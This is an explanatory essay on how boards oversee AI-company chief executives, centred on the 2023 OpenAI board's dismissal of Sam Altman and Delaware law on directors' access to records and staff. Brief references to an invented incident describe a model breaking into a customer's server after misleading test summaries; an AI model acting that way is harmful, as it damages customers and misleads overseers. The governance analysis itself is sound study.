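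OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, and its directors' first duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. By autumn 2023, the board had six members. Three worked at the company: the chief executive, Sam Altman; the president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who researches AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

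Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now has a rival AI company. Many of the participants testified under oath at the trial in spring 2026, two or three years after the events. Sutskever and Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, have since founded their own AI companies. Other details come mainly from reporting by Keach Hagey in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 and by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker in April 2026. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) notes that Farrow and Marantz drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic.

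The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour, not of plotting to misuse AI. The episode therefore tests whether a board can find out that its chief executive is keeping it poorly informed, which is easier than discovering a hidden intention.

### Safety approvals for GPT-4

In late 2022 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4, a more capable successor to the models it already sold. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, reviewed significant releases through a joint panel called the deployment safety board, which was separate from the board of directors.

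In December, Altman told directors that the safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had approved only one. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of Altman, gives these numbers in *OpenAI #12*, a blog post about Hagey's findings. According to The New Yorker, the unapproved features included one for fine-tuning (training the model further for a particular task) and one that used the model as a personal assistant.

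Altman may have made an honest mistake. Toner testified that the safety panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, The Verge, 2026), and a loose process makes confusion about approvals more likely. But if Toner had only asked Altman whether he was sure, he might have given the same answer whether he was mistaken or dishonest. She learned more because the panel kept its own records and she asked for them.

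McCauley learned of a different problem by chance. As she left a board meeting that winter, an employee asked whether she knew about a safety breach in India. Microsoft had tested GPT-4 there in its Bing search engine before the panel approved it. The New Yorker reported that Altman had spent hours briefing the directors without mentioning the test.

The public took much longer to find out. In a letter to Altman, the US legislators Warren and Trahan recount that Microsoft at first denied the test and reversed itself only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out in 2024. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* counts the India release among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. The release was at least partly Microsoft's doing, and Altman, who decided what to bring to the board, may not have thought it worth the directors' time. They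 heard about the breach only because an employee happened to wonder whether they knew.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. According to Robertson and colleagues, she was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", and she had concluded that Altman did not want to help directors oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time and is close to Musk, testified that the whole board had voiced extreme concern about not being told beforehand. She said this was the first complaint about Altman she raised inside the company.

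Two later directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, defended the company in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, to learn how useful its models were in conversation, and had built it on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Few people expected it to become one of the fastest-growing products in history.

This is a good reason for not asking the board's permission, but a less convincing one for telling the independent directors nothing, since an email would have been enough. The phrase "entire board" is also too broad, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors and presumably knew about the launch. Mitchell would expect having more than one executive on the board to help, but none of the three seems to have told the independent directors.

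### The startup fund

In 2021 OpenAI announced a fund to invest in young AI companies. Directors assumed that it belonged to OpenAI, but Altman was its legal owner. Hagey reported that the board got its first hint of this in the summer of 2023, when a director at a dinner party overheard someone complain that the fund's profits would not go to OpenAI's investors. The board then had to ask questions for months to establish who owned the fund.

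In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner explained that she objected because Altman had kept telling directors he had no financial interest in the company. At the trial, Altman said he had never received any money from the fund. Lopatto and Field (2026), also reporting for The Verge, write that he explained he was only temporarily the general partner, the person who controls a fund, because he was the one senior executive without shares in OpenAI and anyone else would have faced a tax problem. OpenAI moved the fund out of his control in 2024.

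Altman's explanation may be true, but directors needed to know about the fund to judge whether he was as disinterested as he had told them. They could make that judgment about another of his investments. Altman and Brockman both had money in Helion, a nuclear energy company, when OpenAI considered a deal with it. Zilis knew of their stakes and could ask why OpenAI would bet on an unproven technology. Altman testified that he had stayed out of decisions on deals between companies in which he had an interest.

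### GPT-4 Turbo and the general counsel

In 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Murati testified under oath that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. When asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said he had not.

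Murati's check worked like the friendship in Mitchell's university example. Altman stood between two people who could easily talk to each other, and Murati went to the other person directly. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her wider complaint about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person."

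Altman made this statement to an executive rather than the board, and independent directors learned of it only because Murati's material eventually reached them. The statement also does not show what happened to the model. In a sworn pre-trial interview in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety panel, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had included the episode in his memo to the board without speaking to Kwon.

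Mowshowitz thinks skipping the review was defensible and the serious matter was the false account of the lawyer's opinion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, made a similar point. He said a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely claiming that none was required, even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Schizer was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove the facts, not judging whether they had.

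### What Altman told one director about another

In October 2023 Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to Hagey, Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, though McCauley had not said this.

The claim failed because the directors compared what they had been told, but it might well have worked. Sutskever testified that he had found the article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI, and that at one point he had supported removing Toner. If he had believed that McCauley agreed, directors who had never discussed the matter with each other could have formed a majority against Toner.

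Altman disputes that he meant to mislead anyone. In December 2023 someone familiar with his view told The New Yorker that he had been ham-fisted in trying to get a director removed but had not tried to manipulate the board. Directors could check this claim more easily than any other, because they only had to talk to one another without the chief executive and needed no documents, technical knowledge or contact with staff. The directors Lorsch interviewed in the 1980s would have thought such a conversation improper.

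### How Murati's evidence reached the directors

Murati first took her complaints to Altman. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document from September 2022 in which she objected to constant panic, changing priorities and criticism that reached her through other people. She also asked Altman to come to her when he was unsure how a project was going. Murati testified that these concerns were "completely management related".

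Murati had reason to be careful about taking her criticism further. In Hagey's account, Altman responded to it by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the board. Sutskever described this in his memo as subtle retaliation, though OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that he had never asked the head of human resources what happened. If Hagey's account is right, Altman discouraged an executive from speaking to the board without forbidding it.

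Sutskever was a director himself, so he had a route to the board that she lacked. He testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left in 2023. Toner says the dismissal began with a conversation in which Sutskever raised serious concerns with her.

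This supports Mitchell's suggestion, for which he had no evidence, that an executive on the board might privately give independent directors the facts. It also exposes a weakness in his argument, because Sutskever could vote on Altman's future and speak to any director he liked, yet he held back for a year because he thought the others would take Altman's side. A board that looks loyal to its chief executive may therefore learn less from its own members. The independent directors had few other contacts to make up for this. Sutskever said that in 2023 he did not often speak to Toner or McCauley, and that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met.

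After some discussion, the independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, and most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

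Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the independent directors, in an email that would disappear after they read it. He said he was worried about leaks. Asked why he had not sent it to Altman, he replied that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." Altman had allies among staff and investors, and might have persuaded a director to change sides.

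### Evidence that nobody checked

The secrecy that protected the memo also made it hard to verify. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, took Sutskever through its contents and established how much of it was second-hand:

- He wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, and she had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap.
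- He wrote that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. Murati had told him that too, and he did not ask Brockman.
- He named several people who might confirm parts of the story, and suggested that directors talk to at least two of them. He did not know whether anyone had done so.

Sutskever said it had not occurred to him to speak to these people, and that he had fully believed Murati. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He did not withdraw the accusations, and some were based on his own experience. For example, he said that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

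Each extra interview would have strengthened the directors' case but also made Altman more likely to find out about the investigation. A call to Kwon, for example, might have settled what he had told Altman about the safety panel, but Kwon worked for Altman and could have mentioned the call. An outside lawyer could perhaps have interviewed a few people discreetly, or the board could have put Altman on leave and then investigated. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters.

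The directors had evidence besides the memo. Before it arrived, Toner had found the missing approvals, McCauley had heard about India, and the board had learned about ChatGPT and the fund. According to Field, Toner testified that what Sutskever and Murati told directors had added materially to concerns the board already had. McCauley described "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." So a director who discounted everything in the memo that came from Murati would still have had several reasons to distrust Altman's reports, though perhaps not enough to dismiss him without hearing his answer.

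### Why the board could not explain its decision

Sutskever and the three independent directors signed the dismissal on 16 November and made Murati interim chief executive. In their public statement the next day, they wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Altman testified that they told him no more than that in private.

According to Hagey, the directors stayed silent to protect Murati. Much of their evidence was in her screenshots, so a detailed account might have identified her. They were also counting on her support. Toner testified that Murati did not want to stay on as interim chief unless the board could make its decision look legitimate. Murati also never told her own team that her conversations with directors had contributed to the decision, Toner testified. Toner said that Murati wanted to see where opinion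 was heading and didn't realize that she was shaping it herself.

Murati gave a different account, testifying that the directors had not followed a process people could trust or been open about their reasons, and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Mowshowitz infers from Hagey's article that the directors did not even tell Murati why they had fired Altman. If they withheld the reasons at first, they had shared them by Sunday night, when she texted Altman that the board had "walked me through all the reasons". In the same exchange, she said she hoped Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could help undo the decision.

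Murati and Sutskever, who had supplied most of the evidence, then changed sides. Both signed a letter in which more than 750 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Murati's name came first. Sutskever said he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). They could have believed that Altman had misled people and still signed because they thought OpenAI would not survive without him.

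The letter is weak evidence about whether Altman had been candid, because most of its signers had never seen the memo, and they complained mainly about the process. They were also hearing Altman's side. McCauley testified that the directors had received reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

Confidential sources had given the board enough information to make a decision, but too little of it could be used in public. The directors might have avoided this problem by agreeing with Murati beforehand on what they could disclose and what she would say, or by getting some of the evidence another way. The evidence about the GPT-4 approvals, for instance, came from documents that Toner had requested herself, so the directors could have described that incident without exposing Murati.

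Former employees had a further reason to keep quiet. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. When this became public in May 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI" (Fortune, 2024).

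### The WilmerHale review

The settlement that reinstated Altman also brought in a new board led by Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Taylor and Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, formed a committee that hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI said the review covered the management and governance issues the old board had known of, plus others the lawyers identified.

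OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. It concluded that the directors' statement of 17 November accurately gave their reasons, and that they had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. They had been within their rights to dismiss him, the firm concluded, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in Altman, and he rejoined the board.

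The summary does not settle whether Altman misled the directors. The board's statement could accurately give its reasons even if the board was mistaken about him. The finding that his conduct did not mandate removal means only that a reasonable board could have kept him, and it might have done so even if he had misled it about something minor. Readers cannot tell from the summary what the lawyers concluded about the GPT-4 approvals, the fund or Kwon.

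The New Yorker reported that WilmerHale gave its findings to Taylor and Summers orally and did not produce a written report. Companies sometimes choose an oral report because an opponent in a lawsuit may obtain a written one. But directors who joined later had to rely on what two colleagues told them, and could not look up how the lawyers had weighed a particular piece of evidence. Wells Fargo's directors also had a stake in their own investigation, but they published enough for outsiders to follow one missing figure from draft to draft.

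Zilis, who had left the board before the dismissal, testified that her main concern about the aftermath was that the investigators had not told the public what really happened. In 2024, Toner and McCauley responded to the summary by saying they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable.

Taylor and Summers defended the review in their Economist article. They wrote that Toner and McCauley had given it ample evidence, which the committee had considered carefully. They also said that in six months of almost daily contact with Altman they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent, but said he had been too far removed to judge the investigation.

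WilmerHale saw far more documents than the jury did and spoke to people on both sides soon after the events, which is a serious point in favour of its review. The directors' experience of Altman is weaker evidence, because they could not have noticed an omission without another source.

### Altman's account and his allies'

Altman denied at the trial that he had fostered a culture of lying. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he attributed his dismissal to "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and said he was "not trying to deceive the board." When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

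Misunderstanding could plausibly explain some of the incidents. A busy chief executive could be wrong about which features a panel had approved, think a research preview too minor to mention, or misremember a lawyer's opinion. Misunderstanding is a less plausible explanation for all the incidents together, especially since Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever described similar behaviour from different positions. But their accounts were not wholly independent. Sutskever relied on Murati, and the directors relied partly on both, so a single misunderstanding by Murati could appear in several people's testimony.

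Some of Altman's allies say instead that people worried about AI safety staged a coup. Sutskever's answers to Eddy's questions lent this some support. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a funder with close personal ties to Anthropic's founders. On the weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever opposed it. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, but he did not know which side had suggested it. The talks ended very quickly.

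The merger talks took place after the board fired Altman, when it urgently needed someone to run the company, so they do not show why it fired him. Murati and Sutskever complained mainly about how Altman managed people. The coup theory also conflicts with the WilmerHale summary, which Altman's defenders otherwise rely on, because the firm found that concern about product safety was not behind the decision. Toner and McCauley did object to what Altman had told them about safety reviews, but their complaint was that his reports were inaccurate, which a director could believe while also believing that every OpenAI product was safe.

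### What the 2026 verdict decided

Musk claimed in his lawsuit that OpenAI and its founders had betrayed a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit project into a commercial one. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that he had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). Their role was only to advise the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted their finding and dismissed the case.

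The jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint, according to Fortune's report on the verdict (2026). It was never asked whether Altman had been candid with the board in 2022 and 2023. Lawyers on both sides used that history to attack or defend witnesses' credibility, and Musk's side also used it to argue that the nonprofit no longer controlled its company. The verdict therefore neither clears Altman of misleading his directors nor supports the accusation. Musk promised to appeal, PBS reported, but he would have to overturn the finding about the deadline before any court considered the rest of his complaint.

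## What must a chief executive tell the board, and what may directors demand?

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman without having to prove that he had broken any law, because a US board can generally dismiss its chief executive for any reason it honestly thinks is good. The law matters more before a dismissal, when it determines what information directors can demand from the company and what executives must volunteer.

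American companies follow the corporate law of the state where they register. OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large US companies, are registered in Delaware. Much of Delaware's corporate law comes from decisions by its Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes without a jury, and its Supreme Court, which hears appeals.

### What directors may inspect

Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts a company's business under the direction of its board. Section 220(d) gives every director the right to examine the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to a director's job. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper.

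Shareholders have a much weaker right to company records than directors do. Since amendments in 2025, they can usually get only formal documents, such as minutes and the papers directors received for their decisions. To get more, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are essential. A shareholder who suspects that a chief executive hid something from the board will therefore mostly see what the board saw. In the hypothetical safety incident, a director could demand the engineer's note and the test logs, but a shareholder probably couldn't get either.

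Judges read the directors' right broadly. Jason Kalisman, a director of Morgans Hotel Group, asked in 2013 whether a deal was in the works, and the company's lawyer said no. Days later the lawyer sent him eleven documents, 385 pages in all, about a deal with another director's companies that the board would vote on the next day. The judge, Travis Laster, ruled largely for Kalisman. As Laster (2013), in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, explained, a director's right to information is "essentially unfettered", and a company can't choose which directors see what. The right even covers confidential legal advice to the company, with three exceptions:

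- The directors agreed to narrower access in advance.
- The board openly formed a committee without the director, and the advice was for that committee.
- The director and the company are so clearly in conflict that the director can no longer expect the board's lawyers to act for them both.

A board could use the last two exceptions to shut out a director who asks awkward questions. But Laster held that the conflict at Morgans began only on the day of the vote, because the other directors had misled Kalisman until then. He also held that a board cannot refuse a director information just because it fears a leak. Morris James, a Delaware law firm, calls a 2016 decision "almost unprecedented" because it limited a director's access. That director meant to use the records to compete with the company or harm it.

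A chief executive also cannot cut off a director's access by declaring the director an adversary. The office-rental company WeWork refused to give legal documents to a committee of its directors, arguing that the committee had become its opponent, according to National Law Review. In 2020 Bouchard, the head of the Court of Chancery, ruled that management has no authority to unilaterally withhold such documents from a director.

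The same right can help a chief executive, because most chiefs are also directors. Duane Morris' *Director Access to Corporate Books and Records* describes a 2019 case in which a court upheld this right for John Schnatter, the founder and former chief of Papa John's, who had fallen out with the rest of the board. A board that wants to keep its legal advice from a chief it suspects may therefore have to form a committee openly, which would alert the chief.

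### Why it is safe to rely on officers' reports

Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers and employees. The practical reason is that directors cannot verify every detail they are given, according to H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, part of a free law textbook.

The protection can also leave directors better off if they don't look further. Suppose one director in the invented safety incident reads that the team has resolved all issues, believes it and approves the release. If the model later breaks into a customer's server, section 141(e) should protect that director. A director who asked for the logs, found the 14 runs and the three misleading summaries, and let the release go ahead anyway might have to explain in court why they ignored a warning.

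A director who asks for the logs and acts on them is also safe, but acting could mean delaying a launch and quarrelling with the chief executive. A director who wants to avoid that quarrel has a reason not to ask. The protection for relying on others does not cover a director who deliberately avoids bad news, because that reliance is not in good faith.

### The duty to have a reporting system

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage". They had to respond to warnings they received, but apparently did not have to arrange to receive them. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) traces how this changed.

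In the *Caremark* case of 1996, the judge William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that gives managers and the board timely, accurate information about legal compliance and business performance. Allen thought directors should be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure, such as not trying at all, partly because a harsher test would discourage good people from joining boards. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this reasoning and held that directors can be liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any system, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags.

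*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is a case of the first kind. In 2015, three deaths were linked to listeria bacteria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. Managers had received reports of positive listeria tests at some of the company's plants. According to Midpage, a legal research service, the shareholder who sued alleged that the board had no food-safety committee, no arrangement for regular safety reports, and no record in its minutes of discussing the repeated positive tests. Blue Bell pointed to its compliance with food regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's answer that nominal compliance did not mean the board itself had a system for monitoring food safety. The court let the case proceed. It left directors wide discretion over how to monitor, but Skadden (2019) quotes it as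 requiring that a board at least "try".

A court could well decide that model safety is as central to an AI company as food safety is to an ice-cream maker. But directors' duty is to make an honest attempt at a reporting system, and even a weak system can satisfy it. The board in the invented safety incident might therefore meet the standard, because its board pack has a line on safety testing.

Most of these claims fail because a shareholder must show bad faith. Goodwin (2019) explains that the directors must have known they were not doing their jobs, or have ignored red flags. The shareholder is also suing on the company's behalf, and the board normally controls the company's lawsuits. To sue without the board's approval, the shareholder must usually plead specific facts showing that the directors can't judge the claim fairly, before any chance to question witnesses. Sullivan & Cromwell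 notes that the plaintiff in *Marchand* found such facts through an inspection demand. The 2025 amendments make that harder, though shareholders can still get minutes and point out what is missing from them.

Courts usually don't hold directors liable if they responded to a problem. In March 2023 Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that McDonald's directors had failed to address sexual harassment (Goodwin, 2023). By 2019 the board had discussed the complaints, and the company was revising its policies and training.

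Directors can also avoid liability for a poor decision. At the payments company Block, a committee of directors approved buying the music service TIDAL for $306 million. The committee knew that TIDAL was failing and under criminal investigation, and that the chief executive, Jack Dorsey, was the only manager who supported the deal. According to a summary on Justia, the purchase was by all accounts a terrible decision, but independent directors who act in good faith face no meaningful threat of liability for such decisions.

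### What officers must report

The claim against the McDonald's directors failed, but about five weeks earlier the court had allowed one against David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, to proceed. Shareholders alleged that Fairhurst had harassed employees and ignored signs that others were doing so. His lawyers argued that the duty of oversight applied only to directors, and no Delaware court had expressly held otherwise.

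Laster ruled that officers, the company's senior executives, also have this duty. An officer must make a good-faith effort to gather the information needed to run and report on their own area, and must deal with red flags or report them upward. The chief executive's area is the whole company. An officer may have to report an especially serious warning even if it concerns another department. Laster reasoned that officers are at the company all the time, while directors meet a few times a year and cannot supervise what nobody tells them about. He added that officers are agents of the company, and agents must pass on facts that the people they work for would want to know.

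Earlier cases had pointed the same way. In 2009 the court allowed a claim to proceed against two senior executives of the insurer AIG who were also directors. It inferred from the complaint that they had known of misconduct and concealed it from the independent directors, despite a duty to disclose it. In a 2018 case about the drug maker Akorn, the judge cited evidence that the chief executive chaired a quality committee but never read the quality reports he received.

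Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (2023), saw "a certain logic" in the McDonald's ruling but objected to how Laster reached it. The shareholders had accused Fairhurst of a lack of care, which is not enough for this kind of claim. In his view, Laster in effect rewrote their complaint to allege bad faith.

A more serious limitation of the ruling, for a board worried about its chief, is that officers can meet the duty by reporting to a more senior officer, who for most of them is the chief executive. In the invented safety incident, a vice-president who gave the chief the engineer's full note might have done everything the law required, even if the chief then hid it from the board. Officers are also liable only for bad faith, so one who honestly believed the problem was solved would not be liable.

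### The Market Basket ruling

A ruling from April 2026 concerns Arthur T. Demoulas, who openly kept his board uninformed while he was chief executive of Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with almost $8 billion in annual revenue. His three sisters together owned most of the shares, and from 2019 they gradually replaced his allies on the board with independent directors.

*DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026) describes how Demoulas kept directors at a distance. He refused to give them his mobile number, said he did not use email, and did not want them visiting headquarters. He came to board meetings without other managers. When a director asked him to bring the company's head merchant, he answered that he was the head merchant and came to every meeting. His personal lawyer was the company secretary, and her draft minutes of one tense meeting left out that he had asked each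 director whether they would fire him.

In August 2024 the board asked Demoulas for budgets, a say over building projects above $10 million before he committed to them, and presentations from the heads of key departments. By the following March he had provided no budget and brought in no department heads to present. The directors then heard rumours that his lieutenants were planning a staff walkout. They suspended and later dismissed him. Laster found that they had acted in good faith, although Demoulas had proved that he ran the business well.

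A Delaware board can therefore remove a chief executive who resists its oversight, even while the business is doing well. But the directors knew what Demoulas was withholding because he refused their requests. A more careful chief executive would have seemed to comply by presenting a budget and bringing a few loyal managers, and the directors might not have known what was missing.

Winning in court also does not stop employees from walking out. An earlier board had fired Demoulas in 2014, partly for failing to give it information. A walkout and a customer boycott then nearly bankrupted the company, and he returned within months. Laster found that he had led the revolt, which Demoulas denies. As at OpenAI, employees' support for the chief executive outweighed the board's right to dismiss him.

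### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

Section 141 also applies to nonprofit corporations unless their charters provide otherwise, so their directors can rely on officers' reports too. A nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue over poor oversight, so that role falls mainly to the state attorney general.

Directors of a nonprofit that controls a company, as OpenAI's nonprofit does, may also struggle to get the company's records. Section 220 expressly lets shareholders inspect some records of a company's subsidiaries, but its clause on directors mentions only the corporation's own records. A court might still let a nonprofit's director see whatever the nonprofit could obtain. But a chief executive who wanted to delay could argue that the safety logs belong to the company, whose board the director does not sit on. Putting the same people on both boards would remove that argument.

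Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, so their charters state a public purpose. Directors must balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people whom the company materially affects. Delaware law protects their decision if it is informed, disinterested and not irrational. The company must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose.

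These rules do not expressly require the chief executive to tell the board more. They do widen what directors need to know, because a danger to the public bears on their decisions even if it doesn't threaten profits. But only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

### How much this helps against a dangerous chief

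Most of these rules help only after the harm is done. Laster acknowledges that directors may learn of an officer's failure to report only after "a corporate trauma". The *Marchand* ruling came four years after the deaths. The prospect of damages may keep an ordinary executive honest, but not one who expects to be beyond a court's reach by the time it rules.

Section 220(d) is more useful because directors can invoke it before anything goes wrong, but they have to know what to ask for. Toner could request records of the GPT-4 approvals because Altman had told the board about them, whereas McCauley could not have asked for records of a test in India that she had never heard of.

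Directors can partly solve this by asking for whole categories of records, such as every safety report from the past quarter or a list of everyone with access to an unreleased model. In the invented safety incident, a director who compared the team's tracking sheet with the board pack would have noticed the password problem without knowing that the engineer's note existed. But the comparison would take time and expertise, and the chief could still dispute the request. If the director sued to enforce it, even a fast lawsuit might last longer than the five weeks before the release, and the chief would learn what the director suspected.

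A chief executive can also keep a plan out of the records, and section 220(d) gives directors access only to documents. A director could use it to read the engineer's note, but not to make the engineer explain it.

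## Can directors go directly to employees below the chief executive?

A director of a Delaware company has a legal right to read the company's records, but whether the director can talk to the people who wrote them depends mostly on company policy. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to publish governance guidelines that cover directors' access to management. Under many of these guidelines, directors have access to any officer or employee but are expected to arrange conversations through the chief executive or the company secretary, or to copy the chief executive on anything they write. A director who arranges a conversation through the chief executive reveals whom they want to question, and perhaps why, before asking anything.

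Many chief executives would rather directors didn't ask for direct access to employees. Sharpe cites a 2001 survey of 132 chief executives by Boston Consulting Group and Harvard Business School. Almost half of the North American respondents did not agree that directors should have access to employees and facilities outside the boardroom, and another quarter were unsure. The survey is old, and opinion may have shifted after the corporate scandals that followed.

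### Ways to reach staff

In the most open arrangement Sharpe describes, directors can speak to managers, other key employees and customers without an intermediary. In the invented safety incident, a director could phone the engineer and ask what the team had done about the 14 runs. But the director would have to know which of several hundred people to phone, and the engineer would have to decide how frank to be while the chief executive still controlled promotions and pay.

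Boards more often hold private meetings with the heads of particular units. The New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees to meet the internal auditors separately from management. US sentencing guidelines, which treat a company more leniently if it has a good compliance programme, call for the people who run the programme to have direct access to the board or one of its committees. A board could give the company's heads of risk and safety the same access. The chief executive will know about these meetings, but if they take place every quarter whether or not anything is wrong, the chief executive can infer little from the fact that one was held.

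A chief executive can influence these meetings before they happen. A chief who hires the head of safety, sets the unit's budget and decides which tests it runs can leave that person with little to report. At WorldCom, the internal auditors reported mostly to the finance chief, who was running the fraud. Boards can limit this influence by insisting that nobody they meet in private is hired, paid or dismissed without their approval. Even then, a head of safety may know only what subordinates have reported, which in the invented incident was one row of a tracking sheet.

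Site visits let directors meet employees further below the chief executive. Sharpe quotes research by Colin Carter and Jay Lorsch in which directors said they learned more about the business from casual conversation with managers, often over meals or on the way to company sites, than in board meetings. But managers usually plan these visits and choose who joins the directors for lunch. A director will probably learn more by arriving at short notice and choosing where to sit.

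Some boards let directors sit in on managers' meetings. David Larcker and Brian Tayan of Stanford described in 2018 how Netflix directors attend senior managers' monthly and quarterly meetings as observers. They can hear managers disagree before anyone has condensed the argument into a board paper. But the chief executive is usually in the room too, and can discuss sensitive subjects elsewhere. Directors would have learned more from the weekly review at which the team lead summarised the engineer's note, but few have time for meetings at that level. At larger German companies, employees elect some members of the supervisory board. The chief executive can't choose or dismiss those members, but they may know more about employment issues than about software tests.

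Sharpe proposes a board ombudsperson, an employee who could hear colleagues' concerns in confidence on the directors' behalf. Many companies already have an ombudsperson for compliance matters, but that person often reports to the chief executive. Employees may trust a colleague more than a visiting director, or they may suspect the colleague of spying for senior management, so Sharpe suggests using several channels together.

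Hotlines are the most common channel. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committees of US listed companies to set up a way for employees to raise accounting and auditing concerns confidentially and anonymously. According to The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025), most companies now have a hotline, an industry of outside firms runs them, and some hotlines have uncovered accounting misreporting. *The Benefits of a Fraud Hotline* (2003) describes a secretary who knew that her company's president and chief executive had written false invoices. She said she didn't know whom to tell, because he was in charge and there was no hotline.

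The chief executive's power over a hotline depends on who reads the reports first. If a compliance officer who works under the chief executive sorts them and sends the board a quarterly count, that officer may see a complaint about the chief executive before any director does. The legal requirement also covers only accounting and auditing, so a company could meet it without giving engineers anywhere to report a model's misbehavior.

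### German, British and Californian rules

Germany, the UK and California each legally require some form of access, but the requirements apply to different companies and different kinds of concern.

| | Germany: Stock Corporation Act, section 107(4) | UK: whistleblowers' champion | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Listed companies, banks and insurers | Banks (except small deposit takers) and insurers | AI developers with very large models and over $500 million in annual revenue |
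| Contact with staff | Audit committee members question heads of units | Staff use a channel that a director oversees | Staff who handle serious safety risks report anonymously |
| What directors receive | The answers | A report at least yearly on how well the channel works | The reports and the company's responses, at least quarterly |
| What the chief learns | That the committee has asked | Depends on how the firm runs the channel | The reports, unless they accuse the chief |

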